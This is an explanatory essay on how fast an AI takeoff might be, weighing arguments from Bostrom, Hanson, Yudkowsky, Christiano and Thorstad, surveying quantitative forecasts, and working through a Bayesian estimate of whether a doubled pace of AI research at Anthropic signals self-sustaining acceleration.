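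### Whether the crossover has happened

More money doesn't always bring faster progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, but Grace found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. This was a quick look at a single technology, but it is a reason to doubt that a rush of investment would by itself shorten takeoff.

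The crossover matters because the gain from improving an AI depends on how much of the work the AI does. Suppose the rest of the world puts ten units of effort into improving an AI and the AI puts in one. If the AI becomes twice as good at the work, the total rises from 11 units to 12, or about 9%. If the AI supplies all the effort, the same improvement doubles the total.

Whether AI companies have reached this point depends on the measure. By OpenAI's count of working days, its agents already do three times as much as its human researchers, which puts the company well past the crossover. But METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI accounts for only a little over a third of the current pace there, with the rest coming from people, chips and everything else.

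### One project or the whole world

Bostrom also thinks that a single project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest during a fast or moderate takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, later published as a book. Hanson accepts that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental work, but he finds it implausible that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could overtake everyone else within weeks. In his view, intelligence is made up of a great many separate abilities, so the project would have to beat the rest of the world at improving hundreds of them at once. If it kept its discoveries secret, it would also lose the money it could make by selling them.

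Yudkowsky thinks a few insights into general reasoning could matter more than all those separate abilities. A project that found them could keep using its gains to improve its own system, and other projects might not be able to use those gains even if they saw them.

Both have been partly right. Leading models take enormous resources to build, and Todd describes Anthropic catching up with OpenAI rather than one company leaving the rest behind. But the same kind of training produced models that can program, translate and prove theorems, so developers didn't have to build a separate module for each ability. Secrecy has also hurt companies less than Hanson expected, because they can sell access to a model without revealing how they made it.

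Takeoff could be fast even if no single project pulls ahead. Burtsev shows that improvements can compound across an industry even if they would fade within each company on its own. Suppose there are two identical companies, and each gain at one leads in the next round to a gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and, through published papers and shared tools, to one 0.4 times as large at its rival. Each company's gains would shrink by 30% a round on its own, but with the gains from its rival they grow by 10% a round, since 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. So even if Hanson is right that no project will take off alone, the world could still have little time to react.

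### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that takeoff will be continuous, with weaker systems changing the world before the most powerful ones arrive. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and almost as useful, so an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is excellent at it.

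Christiano turned this into a testable prediction, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, far above anything in the history of the world economy, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff could easily be a moderate one in Bostrom's terms. Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which this prediction fails.

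Yudkowsky's main counterexample is again human evolution. He argues that a slightly worse version of a human, something like a chimpanzee, would have had almost none of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so chimpanzees didn't evolve to be useful at it. He says AI companies do select for usefulness, and will try to make every version valuable.

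This reply has held up well. Developers have sold each generation of language models, including many mediocre ones. But world output may be a poor indicator of takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If AI gets much better at improving algorithms while most businesses are slow to change, takeoff could be well under way before economic statistics reflect it. Progress would still be continuous, as Christiano expects, but people would get less warning of it from the economy.

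### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance will stay low. Like Hoffman, he objects that Moore's law took ever more effort, and he notes that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance is therefore evidence that recalcitrance rose.

Thorstad also warns about extrapolation. A 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has instead projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

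Another, weaker argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess and Go ratings use a logarithmic scale, which explains much of the result for those two games.

The main reply to Thorstad is that AI's capacity for research may grow faster than the difficulty of the research, as happens when r is above 1. Thorstad also argues against a strong claim, that a sustained explosion will take AI many orders of magnitude beyond people. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not do much to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A jump that packed five years of AI progress into one would leave governments very little time to respond, even if progress then slowed.

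### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of takeoff speed often disagree because forecasters measure from different starting points. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a model by Tom Davidson that starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Davidson guessed that doing 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, and the model's median estimate for getting from 20% to 100% was three years. That isn't much faster than the existing trend. At the tenfold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse report, effective compute would increase that much in four years, or in less than three if gains from post-training are counted.

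Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) instead start from AI that has fully automated AI research and consider only improvements in software. They guessed about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These estimates depend on how much automation speeds up research at first, the returns to research, and how far software is from its limits.

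*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) has the most dramatic result. It models research in several industries at once, so that better software can help improve chips, for example, and higher output can pay for more research. In one simple simulation, where software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, as Ord showed, but the model could still be right that growth would become extremely fast.

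This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. They estimate how strong the loop is now, while the other paper estimates what would happen if AI did all the software research. Basil Halperin worked on both papers.

Many such models also assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a great one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led much of the early work on OpenAI's GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. If AI can't do an essential task, making it more efficient doesn't help. Models that omit this distinction will tend to predict too short a takeoff.

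Other forecasts rely on people's judgement. In 2025, METR asked a small group of forecasters how likely AI progress was to reach three times its earlier pace by 2029. The AI experts typically put the chance at about 20%, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, put it below 10%. Anthropic had already roughly doubled its pace by October 2026, so these estimates now look low. Anthropic's Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but his forecast gives little indication of how quickly that successor would improve.

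Past AI forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

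This is a good reason to give less weight to superforecasters' low estimates and to lower Clark's 60% slightly. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because people can underestimate a steady trend for years even if it never becomes an explosion.

### How much a doubled pace should change a forecast

METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic. How much this should change a forecast depends on how likely METR would have been to find the same thing if no self-sustaining acceleration were coming.

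Suppose somebody gives self-sustaining acceleration a 40% chance before hearing the news. If it is coming, they think there is a probability of 0.8 that they would see a doubled pace by now. If the speed-up is one-off, they put that probability at 0.5, since a better training method, more chips and more staff could also double the pace. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of self-sustaining acceleration given the news is

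(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 52%

The news raises the estimate by only 12 percentage points, because a doubled pace isn't much more likely in one case than in the other. If the probability that a one-off speed-up would produce a doubling were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the estimate would rise to 84%. Most of the argument should therefore be about that probability.

The 0.8 falls short of 1 because acceleration can be hard to notice at first. Burtsev shows that when a loop has only just become self-sustaining, its extra growth is close to zero, so it looks like ordinary progress. Growth may also stay slow. If each gain leads to another 1.1 times as large and a round takes six months, the effect of an early gain needs at least seven rounds, or about three and a half years, to double. The 52% chance of self-sustaining acceleration is therefore not an estimate of the chance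 of a fast takeoff.

In an earlier article, Todd considered four explanations for why Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to represent six months of progress in two: a fluke, an unusually large training run, a breakthrough in general agentic skills, or much more productive researchers. Todd favoured the first two and suggested checking whether the next one or two models also beat the trend. Anthropic's newer internal models have since made a fluke less likely, but they don't show whether the pace will keep rising.

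The observations below would be better at separating self-sustaining acceleration from a one-off speed-up.

| What to watch | If acceleration is self-sustaining | If the speed-up is one-off |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress over the next few generations of models | Keeps rising | Settles near twice the old pace |
| Progress while chips and staff stay fixed | Keeps speeding up | Levels off or slows |
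| Gain in research productivity from each extra point on the capability index | About 15% or more, if r is 1 | Stays well below 15% |
| Companies that use similar agents but adopted new training methods at different times | All keep speeding up as agents improve | Each speeds up once, after adopting the method |
| Source of important new ideas | Increasingly AI | Still mostly people |

The price of computing power is also a useful sign. Todd estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour could run ten GPT-5-level workers. If AI workers became worth $50 an hour each, roughly a US white-collar wage, the chip could earn $500 an hour and rents should rise steeply. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year but rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Rising rents show that AI's work is becoming more valuable, but customer demand could cause this even if research isn't accelerating.

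The most informative observation would be whether progress keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose the probability of seeing this is 0.5 if acceleration is self-sustaining and 0.05 if it isn't. Seeing it would then raise the estimated probability of self-sustaining acceleration from 52% to 91%. Suppose instead that the pace stayed at twice its old level for another year, and that the probability of this is 0.3 if acceleration is self-sustaining and 0.8 if it isn't. The estimate would then fall from 52% to 29%. Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips to find out, but one could give a few research teams a fixed computing budget, supply them with each new model as it arrives, and publish whether their progress speeds up.
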